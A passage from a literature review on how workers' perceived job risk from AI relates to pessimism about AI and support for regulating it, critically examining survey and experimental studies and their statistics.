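| Expects a major impact on workers generally? | Light users | Heavy users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8.6% | 8.8% | 0.2 points |
| Yes | 48.7% | 59.1% | 10.5 points |
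| Difference (translation rate) | 40.0 points | 50.3 points | 10.3 points |

In one passage Ford gives the rates as 0.49 and 0.59, but these are the shares in the "yes" row.

Ford uses the sign of δ to choose among three psychological explanations. It should be positive if using AI makes the risk to one's own job more vivid, negative if people use what they know of AI's faults to reassure themselves, and zero if people have a fixed habit of thinking that bad things happen to others. Since δ is positive and statistically significant, he concludes that use makes the risk more vivid.

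### Why a rate below one does not show bias

A translation rate of 0.40 can arise even when all workers judge their own prospects correctly, so Ford rejects the interpretation that workers are in denial, accepting that AI will change everyone's work but exempting themselves. Suppose 100 workers all know exactly how AI will affect their own jobs. Seventy expect a major impact on workers generally, and 35 of them have jobs that AI will transform. Of the 30 who expect no major general impact, three have such jobs. The translation rate is 35/70 − 3/30 = 0.4.

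AI could transform working life for millions of people and leave millions of others unaffected, so even if all workers judged accurately, some who expect a major general impact would not expect a major personal one, and the rate would be below one. Researchers can't show that people underestimate their own risk without knowing the true risk, and nobody does yet.

Ford argues that comparing the rates for heavy and light users avoids this problem, because it does not require knowing the true risk. That is correct only if the two groups' true risks are similar.

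### Why heavy use may not be the cause

Heavy users may have jobs that AI will change more. Ford replies that they work in every sector, and that greater exposure should make all heavy users expect more personal impact, including those who expect no major general impact. Among people who expect no major general impact, heavy use made no difference to how much personal impact they expected.

This reply is weaker than it looks because Ford's sample was too small to detect a proportional effect of exposure among workers who did not expect a major general impact. Among those who did expect one, heavy users were about a fifth more likely than light users to expect a personal impact. If exposure had the same proportional effect on the other workers, the share expecting a personal impact would rise by about a fifth of 8.6%, or 1.8 points. Ford's p-value for that group implies a standard error of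 about 2.3 points, which is larger than the rise itself. Ford concedes that he cannot separate a proportional effect of exposure from an effect of vividness without exposure scores for tasks instead of his eleven industry categories.

Causation could also run the other way, as Ford acknowledges. A worker who already sees how AI affects her job may use it more for that reason.

The measure of heavy use is also doubtful, because few of the 35% can have been using chatbots several times a day in mid-December 2022. Most were probably thinking of things like voice assistants and film recommendations, so the measure may partly reflect who recognises AI in everyday software. Those people may also have thought more carefully about the other questions. Careless answers to the question about workers in general would pull the translation rate towards zero, as random error in an exposure score does.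 More careful answers from heavy users would therefore raise their rate even if they saw their own risk no differently.

Ford nevertheless predicts that the gap will close as other workers gain experience, and describes heavy users as the rest of the workforce "just a bit early". The Boston Fed's survey gives some reason for doubt, since the gap it found was still wide in December 2025, after AI use had spread widely for three years. Its questions were about job loss, not impact, so it does not test Ford's prediction directly.

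### Perceived job threat and wider harm in four countries

Jacobs asked directly whether AI would be good or bad, whereas Pew's question was about its impact. He combined his questions into a personal index and a societal index. The personal index covers the likelihood that AI will replace or greatly change the respondent's job, and its expected effect on the quality and number of jobs in the respondent's industry. The societal index covers AI's effect on jobs nationally, the economy, politics and the country overall.

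In Britain and the United States, workers expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Denmark and especially in India, they expected it to be worse for themselves. Workers there who used AI in their jobs saw a greater threat to their own work, and a smaller threat to society, than other workers did. The comparison between personal and societal harm is imprecise, though, because half of the personal index concerns the respondent's industry, and therefore partly other people.

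Jacobs found that workers who thought AI more likely to replace them were less pessimistic about its effect on national politics, which has little to do with anyone's job. If perceived job threat made people more negative about AI generally, these workers should have been more pessimistic. A rise of one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average answer) in expected replacement went with a fall of 0.08 to 0.30 standard deviations in pessimism about AI's effect on politics. The fall was smallest among people who worked mainly for pay and largest among those who valued status. Jacobs compared workers within the same country and allowed for age, sex, education and income, so the optimism of the Indian sample does not produce this result.

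Expected replacement here probably measures how capable people think AI is, rather than how much they fear it. People who think AI can do their jobs may also expect it to do a great deal of good, as many of Jacobs's respondents did for their own industry.

The result reversed when Jacobs measured expected harm to jobs in the respondent's industry instead of expected replacement. One standard deviation more expected harm was associated with a rise of 0.41 to 0.54 in political pessimism, and the share of variation his model explained increased from 16% to 34%. But respondents answered both questions by rating AI's effects from very positive to very negative. Someone who generally dislikes AI will choose the negative end twice, whether or not she has thought about her industry. Jacobs accepts that this inflates the link somewhat.

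Among workers with the same expectation of being replaced, white-collar workers were as pessimistic about AI's effect on politics as manual and service workers (estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations, standard error of 0.03).

### Support for rules on AI

People who are pessimistic about AI do not necessarily support regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to rate their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They recruited the respondents from online panels in December 2025. The average answer was 5.28 (SD 1.63), and national averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

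Lundgren and Tallberg then estimated how support varied with each personal characteristic, holding the others and the country constant. They divided occupations into three broad classes and compared each with people outside the labour force. Support was 0.08 points lower among professionals and managers, 0.01 lower among skilled non-manual workers and 0.09 lower among manual workers. None of these differences is statistically significant.

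Perceived risk made a much larger difference. Respondents also rated AI's effect on human society from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). Those who chose 5 to 7 scored 0.63 points (about 0.4 standard deviations) higher on support for regulation than those who chose 1 to 3. This gap is about as large as the one between people with high and low education (0.66) or high and low income (0.62).

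Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the lack of occupational differences means concern about job loss is widely shared. Their occupational classes are too broad to test this well. A class of "professionals and managers" includes both accountants and hospital managers, and its average hides any difference between them. The classes should still be informative about the divide between desk work and manual work, where different exposure scores are most consistent with each other. The estimates for professionals and manual workers are almost identical.

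The regression may also understate the effect of occupation because it holds perceived risk constant. If an exposed job makes people see AI as riskier, and this makes them want rules, the regression will attribute that effect to perceived risk. The missing effect is unlikely to be large, however. If working in an exposed job moved 20 in every 100 people from the low-risk group to the high-risk group, average support for regulation would rise by 0.2 × 0.63, or 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. The controls for education and income are harder to dismiss, since exposed workers have more of both and so do supporters of regulation. The result shows that occupational class adds almost nothing once schooling, income and perceived risk are known, but not that exposed and unexposed workers have the same views on average.

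Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. This preference was about as strong for policing and war as for the workplace. If fear for jobs were the main reason for it, it would probably have been stronger for the workplace.

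In all three areas, people who expected AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly. Personal stakes could explain this for the workplace. But the pattern also held for war, where few respondents have a job to lose, which suggests that the question partly measured general pessimism about AI.

One comparison involves occupation. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured safety over innovation less than people with none of the three, by 8.5 percentage points, and favoured government over company rule-making more, by 8.6 points. Many of them work in occupations with high theoretical exposure, so fear for their jobs should have pushed them towards safety. Perhaps they expect to gain from AI. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, and it cannot separate the effect of a professional job from the effects of income and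 education.

### Different worries and different policies

People with different worries may agree that AI "requires regulation" while wanting different rules. *Unpacking Technological Risks* (Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego, 2025) used a survey of workers in Spain to separate three worries about new technology at work: fear that it would take over the respondent's job, "technostress" (the strain of having to work with it), and general apprehension about its effects on the workplace. The policies in the survey were compensation for lost jobs, retraining, and "technological protectionism", which means slowing or preventing the introduction of technology.

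Bicchi and his colleagues found that workers who worried about being replaced were modestly more likely to support some forms of redistribution. Workers with technostress or general apprehension were more likely to support protectionist policies, but no more likely to support redistribution. Workers who expect a machine to take their jobs may see this as inevitable and want their income protected, while those who find the technology exhausting or alarming may want less of it. The study did not test these motives, and its results are correlations.

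The link between fear of replacement and redistribution is also fragile. An earlier version of the paper, *Workers support for policies to address digitalization-related risks* (Bicchi, Gallego and Kuo, 2023), found little evidence that any of the worries affected support for compensation or retraining, though its finding on protectionist policies was the same as in the later version. Workers' objective risk of automation matters even less than worry, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Technological risk and policy preferences*. In another Spanish survey, it was unrelated to their demands for redistribution or for slowing change.

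Jacobs found a similar pattern among 1,667 British workers. Among white-collar workers, each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought AI was to replace them was associated with views about 0.14 standard deviations further left on redistribution and corporate power. Jacobs found no such association among manual and service workers. In the four countries combined, expected replacement was not linked to voting for right-wing or populist parties.

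Personal stakes therefore seem to have some effect on what people want the state to do about incomes. The evidence that they affect demands for rules on AI itself is weaker and comes mainly from findings on technostress. Technostress is a personal experience of work, but people in secure jobs can have it too, and exposure scores probably don't capture it.

### Cultural values and technology workers

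Before ChatGPT, researchers had found that people's values helped to explain their views on AI. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults in April and May 2021. They used four questions to measure each of four values: individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (support for greater equality between groups), a general dislike of risk, and techno-scepticism (distrust of new technology and the people who develop it).

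O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships at once. In their model, people's values and background shape the benefits they expect from AI, for themselves and for society, and all of these shape support for using AI and for governing it. The model covered AI in general and six uses, including labour automation, medical diagnosis and weapons. All four values in the model were important. Expected benefit predicted whether people supported using AI, but not whether they supported governing it.

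This is evidence against the idea that personal stakes explain support for rules. If people wanted rules because they expected to lose from AI, those who expected to benefit should have wanted fewer. However, the model assumes that values shape views on AI and not the reverse. This is plausible for egalitarianism, since few people in 2021 can have changed their minds about equality because of AI. It is less convincing for techno-scepticism, because distrust of technology already includes distrust of AI.

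The study also surveyed 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI, 93.5% of whom had worked in computing or another technical field. They supported using AI more than the public did, but were no more supportive of regulating it. Their training may have reassured them, or people who like technology may have chosen to study it. In 2021, AI could do little of their work, so their answers don't show how programmers judge AI now that it writes much of the code at leading AI companies.

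Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear effect of left-right ideology on support for regulation, although their measure included attitudes to income equality. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, because Lundgren and Tallberg's regression held perceived risk constant. If egalitarians want rules because they see AI as riskier, ideology would appear not to matter in that regression. Values may also have different effects in China or India than in the United States.

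### How far perceived risk restates support for rules

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people's belief about how risky AI is predicted their support for regulation much better than their occupation did. Some of this advantage may arise only because the questions about risk and regulation are similar. This problem is most extreme in Ford's analysis, which has no question about policy but predicts one answer from another that differs only in whom the question is about. People who expected a major impact on workers in general were 40 to 50 percentage points more likely to expect a personal one. Among otherwise similar workers, those in information technology were 16 points more likely to expect a personal impact than those in hospitality, Ford's comparison industry. This smaller difference may still be more useful to a regulator, because it links people's expectations to their circumstances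 rather than to their answer to a nearly identical question.

Lundgren and Tallberg's questions are further apart. A person can see AI as a great opportunity and still want rules for it, as most people do with aviation, or see it as dangerous and believe that no government can control it. Their results suggest that respondents did separate their view of AI from their view of rules for it. Support was lower among people who were young, had little education or had a low income. Yet among those who saw AI as an opportunity, even young British men outside the labour force with little education and a low income had a predicted score of 4.4, above the midpoint of 4.

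Respondents who chose the exact midpoint on risk supported regulation least, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw AI as an opportunity. If the questions about risk and regulation measured the same attitude, support would rise steadily with perceived risk. A likelier explanation is that some people chose the middle option for every question. About 39% of the sample failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, though excluding them barely changed the experiment's results.

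The experiment's questions also overlap somewhat, because calling AI a risk and preferring a proposal to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" express nearly the same view. Perceived risk was much less related to whether respondents wanted governments or companies to write the rules, or whether they wanted those rules to be national or international. It therefore helps indicate how much protection people want, but is a poor guide to the form they want it to take.

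Even if overlap accounted for three-quarters of perceived risk's 0.63-point effect, the remaining 0.16 points would be nearly twice the largest occupational difference. This comparison uses broad classes of job. A task-level exposure score might predict views on regulation better, but neither Ford, Jacobs, nor Lundgren and Tallberg used one to do so. They also asked about beliefs and policy in the same sitting, so a passing mood or a recent news story could have affected both answers. Asking the same people about risk and then, several months later, about rules would remove much of that problem.

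## Experiments that tell people about the risk to jobs

Workers who fear for their jobs differ from other workers in many ways, so comparing the two groups in a survey can't isolate the effect of the fear. Several research teams have therefore run survey experiments that try to change the fear by giving randomly chosen groups different news about technology and work. In most of these experiments, the news made people a little more worried about jobs but had little effect on what they wanted governments to do.

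A typical experiment compares people who read about job losses with a control group that reads nothing or a placebo group that reads about something else. Such experiments can show the effect of information from a few paragraphs of news, but not the effect of working for years in an exposed job.

### Fear for one's own job

In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner asked 3,012 employed people in Germany what share of the core tasks in their occupation machines could do (*Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, 2023). They then told a random group what experts at the Federal Employment Agency's research institute had estimated for their occupation. Of the respondents, 67.5% had underestimated the share, 21.4% had overestimated it and 11.1% had come within five percentage points. In the more automatable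 occupations, the median guess was 30% and the median expert estimate was 75%.

Learning the expert figure raised an index of workers' worries about their future at work by 0.097 standard deviations. This average effect is small, but it includes the fifth of workers who had guessed too high, many of whom probably found the news reassuring. The effect on plans was clearer. In the more automatable occupations, people without the information put their chance of taking further training within two years at 37.6%, and the figure was 4.6 percentage points higher among people who had the information. In the other occupations, the information made no difference to training plans.

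*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) describes a similar experiment, in which workers were told how likely they were to lose their jobs. The effects came mostly from workers whose risk was higher than they had thought. The information did not make people keener to retrain or change occupation, but it made them more likely to say they would join a union to seek job protection.

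UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults different information about when AI might threaten jobs. In March 2024, three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in jobs from software engineer to nurse, by 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A control group received no date. Nearer dates generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. The three groups together were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were the same.

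According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. Chance is an equally good explanation. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups was √(2/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations. The experiment then had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16, about 2.8 standard errors. If each forecast had raised worry by 0.097, as the personal information did in Germany, each comparison with the control group would have had only about a 40% chance of being significant, so roughly one significant result out of three would be expected.

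### News about one's own kind of work

Menon and Zhang's forecasts covered many professions at once, so they could not show whether people respond more to a threat to their own kind of work. Heinrich and Witko (2025) tested this in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*. Some respondents read news about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, and others read about its effects on white-collar, cognitive work. If people are concerned about workers in general, either story should raise support for regulation compared with the placebo group. If personal stakes matter too, each story should have a larger effect on people who do the kind of work it describes.

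Using two stories matters because one may be more alarming regardless of the reader's job. Suppose the white-collar story raises support for regulation by 8 points among white-collar workers and 4 among routine workers, while the routine story raises it by 2 and 4 points respectively. Stories that match the reader's job have an average effect of (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points, and those that don't match have an average effect of (4 + 2)/2 = 3. A match therefore adds 3 points. The white-collar story has a larger average effect, but this doesn't bias the comparison because each story appears once in each average.

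Heinrich and Witko found only modest responses on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the AI news, in the way the researchers had predicted. This is some of the best evidence that personal stakes can shape support for regulating AI. However, Heinrich and Witko could not assign knowledge at random. Knowledgeable people may have responded more because they better understood what the news meant for their jobs, or because they differ in education or interest in politics.

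### Slowing technology or compensating workers

In November and December 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,100 people in Spain's workforce about new technology for *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* and found little alarm. Some 53% expected new technology to help their job prospects over the next five years, and 19% expected it to harm them. In the control group, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of technology at work, and fewer than 5% wanted the government to slow it down.

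Gallego and colleagues measured each worker's risk of automation in two ways. The first, a standard score for how routine an occupation is, did not predict concern after they controlled for income, employment and broad type of occupation. The second, based on how often the worker did ten tasks that machines were unlikely to take over, did predict concern. Between the lowest and highest fifths of risk on this measure, the chance of being somewhat concerned rose from 10% to 20%, and the chance of being very concerned rose from about 2% to 5%. This supports the suspicion that scores based on job titles miss much of what workers experience.

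The task-based measure also weakly predicted support for slowing technology, but the link was no longer significant after Gallego and colleagues accounted for concern. The most concerned workers scored 28 points higher than the least concerned on a 100-point scale of support for slowing technology, but they were no more likely to support higher unemployment benefits or social spending.

To test whether concern causes these views, Gallego and colleagues asked a random third of the sample about technology at work just before the policy questions. Another third answered similar questions about trade, a sixth answered questions about an environmental threat, and the remaining sixth answered no extra questions. The technology questions mentioned both good and bad effects, to draw attention to the subject without favouring either side. People who answered them supported slowing technology somewhat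 more than the control group did, but supported benefits and social spending about as much.

The researchers expected the questions to affect pessimists most, but they had asked only this third of the sample how pessimistic they were. They therefore trained a machine-learning model on those answers to predict everyone's pessimism from characteristics such as age, income and political ideology. Thinking about technology raised support for slowing it among predicted pessimists but had no effect among predicted optimists, and neither group became more favourable to compensation.

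The experiment is better evidence than the survey, but it has two weaknesses. The predicted pessimists are people whose backgrounds are associated with pessimism, and they may respond differently for reasons other than pessimism. Also, both questions about compensation mentioned higher taxes, while the question about slowing technology mentioned no drawback, which may explain part of the difference in support.

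Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, describe a later experiment that found a similar split. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

Other experiments found no effect on policy views. Zhang ran three of them before her work with Menon and published them in 2022 as *No Rage Against the Machines*. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), making people more aware of workplace automation neither increased their support for policies that prepare workers for it nor reduced their opposition to globalisation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence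 that automation was a much greater risk to jobs. Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022) likewise found that an automation story did not increase Americans' support for government intervention, and gives ideas of fairness as one reason.

These null results conflict less with the Spanish experiment than they seem to. Zhang's summary concerns preparing workers, not slowing technology. An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects in different groups. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The findings reduced concern, but they moved policy views in opposite directions depending on people's prior beliefs.

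### Stories about the economy as a whole

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two. The control group read no statement.

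In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. None of the statements significantly changed people's estimates of their own chance of losing their job to technology within five years, which suggests that the increased support for intervention came from concern for society rather than self-interest.

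The experiment also gives some evidence that worry about jobs doesn't spread much to other harms. Battiston and colleagues asked people to write two arguments for or against intervention, and used a language model to sort the answers. The pessimistic statement raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points, but barely changed the share who gave other arguments against AI. However, people could give only two arguments, so job losses may have displaced other worries that had also grown.

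The effects on support for specific policies are harder to interpret. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by similar amounts, so pessimism about jobs cannot fully explain the increase. Battiston and colleagues no longer found effects on policy views when they surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later. With roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up would probably have detected the 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

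*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) draws on a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to see AI as replacing work rather than creating it, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. To test whether the belief was the cause, the researchers ran experiments in Britain and the United States. According to the University of Vienna, participants shown a future in which AI replaced human labour reported significantly less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI than those shown a future in which it created jobs.

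In an earlier version of the paper, Granulo and colleagues reported only the US experiment, which had 400 participants. If each group had 200 people, a difference had to be at least about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant, twice the effect of the personal information in Germany. Significant results from small experiments tend to overstate effects. The experiment also compared the two scenarios only with each other, so it cannot show whether the replacement scenario lowered trust or the job-creation scenario raised it.

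Battiston and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked people whether they would sign a petition on the subject. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change the share willing to sign, while the optimistic one lowered it by 3 percentage points. The pessimistic politician in their experiment promised to protect workers, which may have made political action seem worthwhile. A forecast that AI will replace people, with no such promise, may make action seem pointless. Neither team tested this explanation. If forecasts of replacement do discourage engagement, the people most worried about jobs may be the least likely to reply to regulators' public consultations.

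### Why the effects are small

If telling people about the risk to jobs does not change their views of AI, those views may be fixed, people may already have heard about the risk, or the messages may be too weak. Or people may not base their views on how AI affects them personally. A well-designed experiment could tell these explanations apart, because each would lead to different results.

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
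|---|---|
| Fixed beliefs | People's estimates of their own risk stay the same even after repeated, personal information |
| Earlier news | People who have followed news about AI respond little, and others respond more |
| Weak messages | Effects grow when messages are longer, more vivid or repeated |
| Indifference to personal stakes | People raise their estimates of their own risk but do not change their views on policy |

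Menon and Zhang call Americans' views on automation "stubborn", but evidence from Germany and Italy suggests that views are more flexible. Workers in Germany became more worried when they learned how automatable their occupations were, and in Italy the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points.

Earlier news can explain part of the pattern. In Battiston's control group, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Since 64% already wanted intervention, the pessimistic statement could persuade only the other 36%. Its 6.7-point effect equals about 19% of that group (6.7/36), assuming it turned nobody against intervention. The statement also increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Heinrich and Witko's results fit this explanation less well, because people who know a lot about technology have probably heard the most news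 about it, yet they responded most. Who chooses to read such news may also be part of the explanation, and Heinrich, Archer and Witko have designed experiments to study this.

There is also evidence that the messages are weak. The effects roughly doubled when Battiston and colleagues kept only people who had made fewer than three mistakes in questions about the statement. But the control group had no statement to answer questions about, so this step probably removed careless people only from the other groups, and the comparison was no longer fully random. Using AI is more vivid than reading about it, but Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that it did not make people feel more at risk.

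Indifference to personal stakes is the hardest explanation to test, because news can affect policy views through self-interest only if it first changes how much risk people see to themselves:

effect through personal stakes = change in perceived own risk × effect of perceived own risk on policy views.

In Battiston's experiment, the information barely changed perceived risk, so the result can't show how perceived risk affects policy support. Even personal information may change perceived risk too little to have a detectable effect on support. Suppose it raised concern on the Spanish scale by 0.097 standard deviations, the effect found in the German study. That would be about 2.6% of the length of the scale. Support for slowing technology differs by 28 points between the lowest and highest levels of concern. If concern caused that whole difference, support would rise by 0.026 × 28, or about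 0.7 points out of 100. None of these experiments was large enough to detect that reliably.

People do care about the risk itself. In *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?*, Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter (2024) asked 5,952 Swiss residents in autumn 2023 to choose between careers for an imaginary 40-year-old son or daughter. The careers differed in pay, education, rank and the chance (30%, 45% or 60%) that technology could completely replace the occupation within ten years. The experiment tested what people value, not how they respond to news.

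Cattaneo and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much each feature added to a career's appeal. Lowering automation risk by ten points added 0.532, and raising annual pay by 10,000 Swiss francs added 0.325. People were therefore willing to give up about 16,400 francs a year (0.532/0.325 × 10,000), or about 19% of median pay, for a ten-point lower risk. A more flexible model gave 15,300 francs.

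These sums are too large to reflect lost income alone. Giving up 16,400 francs a year for ten years costs 164,000 francs. For a ten-point reduction in risk to be worth that much, losing the occupation would have to cost 1.64 million francs, or nearly 19 years of median pay. People may dread losing their occupation for reasons other than money, or they may give up hypothetical pay more readily than real pay. Respondents with a university-level education, whose work generative AI is more likely to affect, would give up about 2,000 francs less than those with a secondary education. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that the university-educated group feels better able to cope with technological change.

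A decisive experiment would need to combine features that these studies have used separately. It would first ask people what they believe about AI and how much AI news they follow, then give them estimates of the risk to their own occupation several times over some months. Afterwards it would measure their perceived risk and their views on policy, including rules on harms unrelated to work, such as political misinformation. If perceived risk rose and only views on job protection changed, that would show that personal stakes affect those views but not judgments of AI in general.

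It would also need enough people in exposed jobs. *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, uses vignettes (short invented scenarios) to study what 6,000 people in AI-exposed occupations in the United States, Germany and Italy want governments to do about AI at work. The conference summary includes no results. Because everyone in the sample has an exposed job, the experiment can show how these workers respond to different scenarios, but not whether they respond differently from people whose work AI cannot do.

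## Studies of whether using AI calms or alarms people

In some large surveys, people who use AI worry about it less than people who don't, and in others they worry more. Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used generative AI on the job were more afraid than other workers of losing their jobs to it, and that this fear rose with hours of use. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organisation, surveyed more than 1,500 American workers and found the opposite by a wide margin. Both results could be right if people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, if light and heavy use have different effects, or if the researchers asked about different worries.

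### Surveys in which users worry less

In EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 42% of workers called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs in general, and 24% called it a threat to their own career. Non-users were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to jobs and 18 points more likely to see one to their own career. If these are simple differences between the two groups, about 63% of non-users and 32% of users saw a threat to jobs, and about 36% and 18% saw one to their own career, so non-users were roughly twice as likely to be worried on both questions.

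EIG counted 64% of its sample as AI users, made up of 36% who used AI tools for work and 28% who used them only in private life. Under this definition, a nurse who had once asked a chatbot for a holiday itinerary would have counted the same as a programmer who worked with one all day.

Workers who were pessimistic about work in general worried more about AI. They were 18 to 26 percentage points more likely than others to call AI a threat to jobs if they thought good jobs were hard to find, thought America no longer valued hard work, or disliked their own careers. Rural workers, service workers and people earning under $50,000 a year were 13 to 19 points more likely than others to call it a threat. Age, education and political party made no statistically detectable difference.

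These traits overlap. For instance, only 49% of rural workers used AI, so some of the rural gap may be a gap between users and non-users. EIG addressed the overlap with a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory that divides credit among factors that act together.

The method starts from R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a regression explains. Suppose that AI use alone explains 8% of the variation in worry, that beliefs alone explain 10%, and that the two together explain 15%. If the researcher enters use into the regression first, it adds 8 points and beliefs add 7. If she enters beliefs first, they add 10 points and use adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, use adds 6.5 points and beliefs add 8.5, or 43% and 57% of the variation the regression explains. With more variables, the researcher averages over all possible orders.

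In EIG's analysis, beliefs accounted for 47% of the explained variation in worry about jobs in general and 45% in worry about one's own career. AI use accounted for 37 to 38%, and characteristics such as income and place of residence for 16 to 17%. These are shares of what the regression explained, so they would add up to 100% even if it explained very little. A group of variables also tends to have a larger share when it contains more questions. Each belief accounted for only about 12%, so AI use was by far the strongest single predictor.

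The decomposition does not identify causes. If pessimists avoid AI, part of what it attributes to AI use is due to pessimism, and averaging over the orders in which factors are added can't correct this.

Anthropic's first Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), published in June 2026, found a similar pattern in a much larger survey. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone at the second point ("somewhat worried") or above as worried.

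By that generous definition, 64% worried about job loss, more than about any other harm. The share was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among those who did not use it at all. Daily users were also less likely to worry about cognitive dependency, in which people lose the ability to think for themselves (46% versus 62%).

| Source | Who counts as a user | What respondents were judging | Users | Non-users |
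|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | Anyone using AI, at work or privately | Whether AI threatens jobs in general | About 32% | About 63% |
| EIG | Anyone using AI, at work or privately | Whether AI threatens their own career | About 18% | About 36% |
| Anthropic | People using AI at work every day | Worry about job loss from AI | 54% | 70% |
| Hartley and colleagues | People using generative AI at work | Average chance of losing their own job to AI in two years | 25% | 18% |

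### What changed when people tried AI

The users in all these surveys had chosen to use AI. For *Rage Against the Machine* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia instead ran a randomized experiment. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, all with ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT on three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated document. The median session lasted 28 minutes.

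Afterwards the researchers asked participants how likely they were, within five years, to be replaced by AI or other software or to lose their job for lack of technological skill. On average the two groups gave the same answers. But the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 points more likely to see benefits from AI, both for people like themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

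The ChatGPT group was also more favourable to government-provided training and placed itself further left on a political scale. Evidence of greater support for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits was borderline. Haslberger and colleagues think that using AI prompted sociotropic concern, meaning that people expected to do well from AI themselves but thought others would need help.

That is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they feared for other people's jobs. Someone who has just watched ChatGPT rewrite her email might want state-funded training for herself. The shift in political identity is even weaker evidence, because that question came straight after the ones on social policy, and the researchers suspect that some people adjusted their answer to match their previous ones.

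Although the average for job risk did not change, 14% of people without a degree in the ChatGPT group thought they would probably lose their job to somebody better with technology, compared with 6% in the control group. Among graduates, the figures were 8% in the ChatGPT group and 11% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half an hour with ChatGPT may have shown non-graduates how much a skilled colleague could do with it. But so few people in each subgroup were worried that the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

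The experiment was also too small to rule out a small rise in fear. If 10% of the control group expected to lose their jobs, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 1.9 percentage points, so a true increase of three points would have only about a one-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance.

The study is best treated as history, because the ChatGPT of July 2023 could tidy up an email but could not carry a project through from start to finish. All the participants had accounts, although 23% said they never used them, so the sample left out people who had avoided AI altogether. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* (2025) says that perceived job risk may rise as AI improves and more companies adopt it.

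An experiment from early 2023 gave a slightly different result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang assigned 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. Access cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Access also made people both more concerned and more excited about AI's effect on their occupation, and somewhat more optimistic overall.

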